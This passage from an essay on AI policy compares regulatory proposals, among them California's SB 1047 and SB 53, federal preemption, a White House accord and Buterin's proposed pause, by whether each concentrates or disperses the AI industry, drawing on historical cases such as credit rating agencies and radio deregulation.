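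The pause would create some central power, though narrower than a licensing authority's. The body controlling it could stop everyone, or threaten to, but could not let a favoured company continue while its rivals waited. The scheme would not cover chips made before it began. Buterin regards it as temporary because what needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop in five years.

### Four questions for any rule

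These proposals are too different for a general position on "regulation" to be of much use. Four questions help to separate rules that protect independent sources from rules that threaten them:

- Does it reduce who can build?
- Does it give one body an unchecked veto?
- Does its burden fall with size, so that larger companies spend a smaller share of their revenue on it?
- Does it help users switch?

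Plurality benefits if the answer to the first three questions is no and the answer to the last is yes. The questions do not measure safety, so a rule that does badly on them may still be worth having if it prevents a catastrophe.

California provides two test cases. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train or more than $10 million to adapt. Their developers would have had to test for safety before release and could have faced liability for taking too little care. Buterin rejected the common complaint that the bill threatened open-source AI, because even Meta's Llama 3 was probably below the threshold. He was more worried that training cost was a poor measure of danger. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous. Soon afterwards, DeepSeek trained a leading model for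 a reported $6 million, which the bill would not have covered.

Its successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and is milder. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and build very large models. They must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. They do not need approval before releasing a model.

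Congress may override such state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would suspend these laws for three years. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that in September Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. But VandeHei and Allen reported on December 2 that Congress had passed no new AI laws since Amodei's first call for a slowdown in September. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after President Trump warned them not to. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Trump could veto what they pass.

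A good argument for overriding state AI laws with one federal law is that it could lower compliance costs for small companies. If ten states each passed a different law that cost $300,000 a year to follow, a start-up with $20 million in annual revenue would spend 15% of it on compliance. A single federal law that cost $500,000 a year would take 2.5%. But many small developers are already exempt from laws such as SB 53, so the savings from overriding those laws would go mostly to large companies. Lobbyists would also have only one legislature to win over.

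The remaining proposals are voluntary or ask the government to act. Six companies agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Reuters reported on December 3 that the companies were to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due a month later. Amodei welcomes the Accord but thinks only a law can ensure that every company complies.

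*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed it. A slowdown could reduce the value of shares that many of them probably own, which makes their worry more credible, but it could also protect their employers' lead.

Companies also signed the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, whose title presents open models as a national advantage. OpenAI and Google joined after July 24. Both earn far more from closed models than from the smaller ones whose weights they publish, so their signatures do not commit them to publishing their best models. Google also rents out computing power, so it can profit when customers run other developers' open models on its machines.

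| Proposal | Does it reduce who can build? | Does it give one body an unchecked veto? | Does its burden fall with size? | Does it help users switch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's plan | Yes, if the government blocks a project or chip controls tighten | Government veto, with checks not yet designed | Yes for testing, less so for the waiting period | No |
| White House Accord | No, it is voluntary | No | Yes, but only six companies agreed to it | Not through its reported commitments |
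| *Pacing the Frontier* | Depends on the tools | Depends on who controls them | Depends on the tools | No |
| *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* | No | No | No new burden | Yes, if strong models stay open |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Probably few developers | No | Yes, above its cost thresholds | No |
| SB 53 | No | No | Yes, but small developers escape most duties | Slightly, by publishing safety information |
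| Federal override of state laws | Not by itself | Depends on the federal law | Reduces the cost of following many laws | No, and it could cancel state rules that do |
| Buterin's pause | Yes, nearly everyone for a time | Yes, three bodies could each stop all covered chips | Yes, rich companies survive a pause more easily | No |
| No AI rules | No legal limit, but high costs remain | Not by law | No burden | No |

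Some of these answers are judgements that a supporter could dispute. The veto in Amodei's plan matters most. He asks for a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", which is better than the unpublished federal framework now in use. A real check on the veto would also require published criteria, a deadline for the decision, and a court that could overturn a veto while the model was still worth selling.

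Buterin's pause does worse than SB 53 on almost every question, although Buterin fears central control more than most legislators do. He accepts this because he would use the pause only if the alternative might be far worse. Having no AI rules gets no bad answers on the first three questions, but it does nothing to help users switch providers. In the table, only the open-weights letter and the little information SB 53 provides make switching easier, although this is one of the main requirements for plurality.

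### Rules and deregulation in practice

A rule can centralise even an industry meant to provide independent checks. In 1975, US financial regulators began to rely on credit ratings only from agencies they recognised. They recognised few newcomers, and mergers had left only three agencies on the list by the end of 2002. Companies paid the agencies to rate their debt. The fee did not formally depend on the rating, but a company that disliked its rating could switch to another agency. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed.

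The same could happen to licensed AI evaluators if a few firms did all the testing and the developers chose and paid them. A law could instead have a public body assign evaluators and pay them from a levy proportional to each developer's revenue. Developers would pay about the same in total, but evaluators would depend less on pleasing them. Small developers would also pay a smaller share.

Europe's data protection law can also favour large or American-owned companies by accident, and the US chip rule can do so partly by design.

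Other rules make an industry more open. Since 2003, American mobile phone customers have been able to keep their numbers when they change companies, so a company can no longer keep a customer by owning the number. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud companies to help customers move to a competitor, and from January 12, 2027, it also bans charges for switching. Like the Bell patent order, these rules place the duty on the company that benefits from keeping others out. A similar rule for AI would have to cover stored conversations and the tools a business has built around a model, but it could not guarantee that a competitor's model would behave the same way.

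Deregulation can also centralise ownership. Until 1996, US law limited a company to 40 radio stations nationwide. The Telecommunications Act of that year removed the national limit, and within about six years Clear Channel had grown from roughly 40 stations to more than 1,200. It did not have a monopoly, and no official had directed its growth. It bought rivals because doing so was profitable and now legal. An accelerationist could reply that the internet later gave listeners far more choice than the ownership limit had. This is a fair point about radio, because new competitors needed little money to reach an audience online. But a new frontier AI company needs billions of dollars, and it may have to rent its data centre from the company it hopes to overtake.

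A lack of AI law also lets officials intervene informally, as the White House reportedly did when it began deciding who could use new models. A developer that loses a licence under a published law can ask a court whether the regulator followed that law. If officials instead apply informal pressure and keep their criteria secret, the developer may not know which rule it is accused of breaking.
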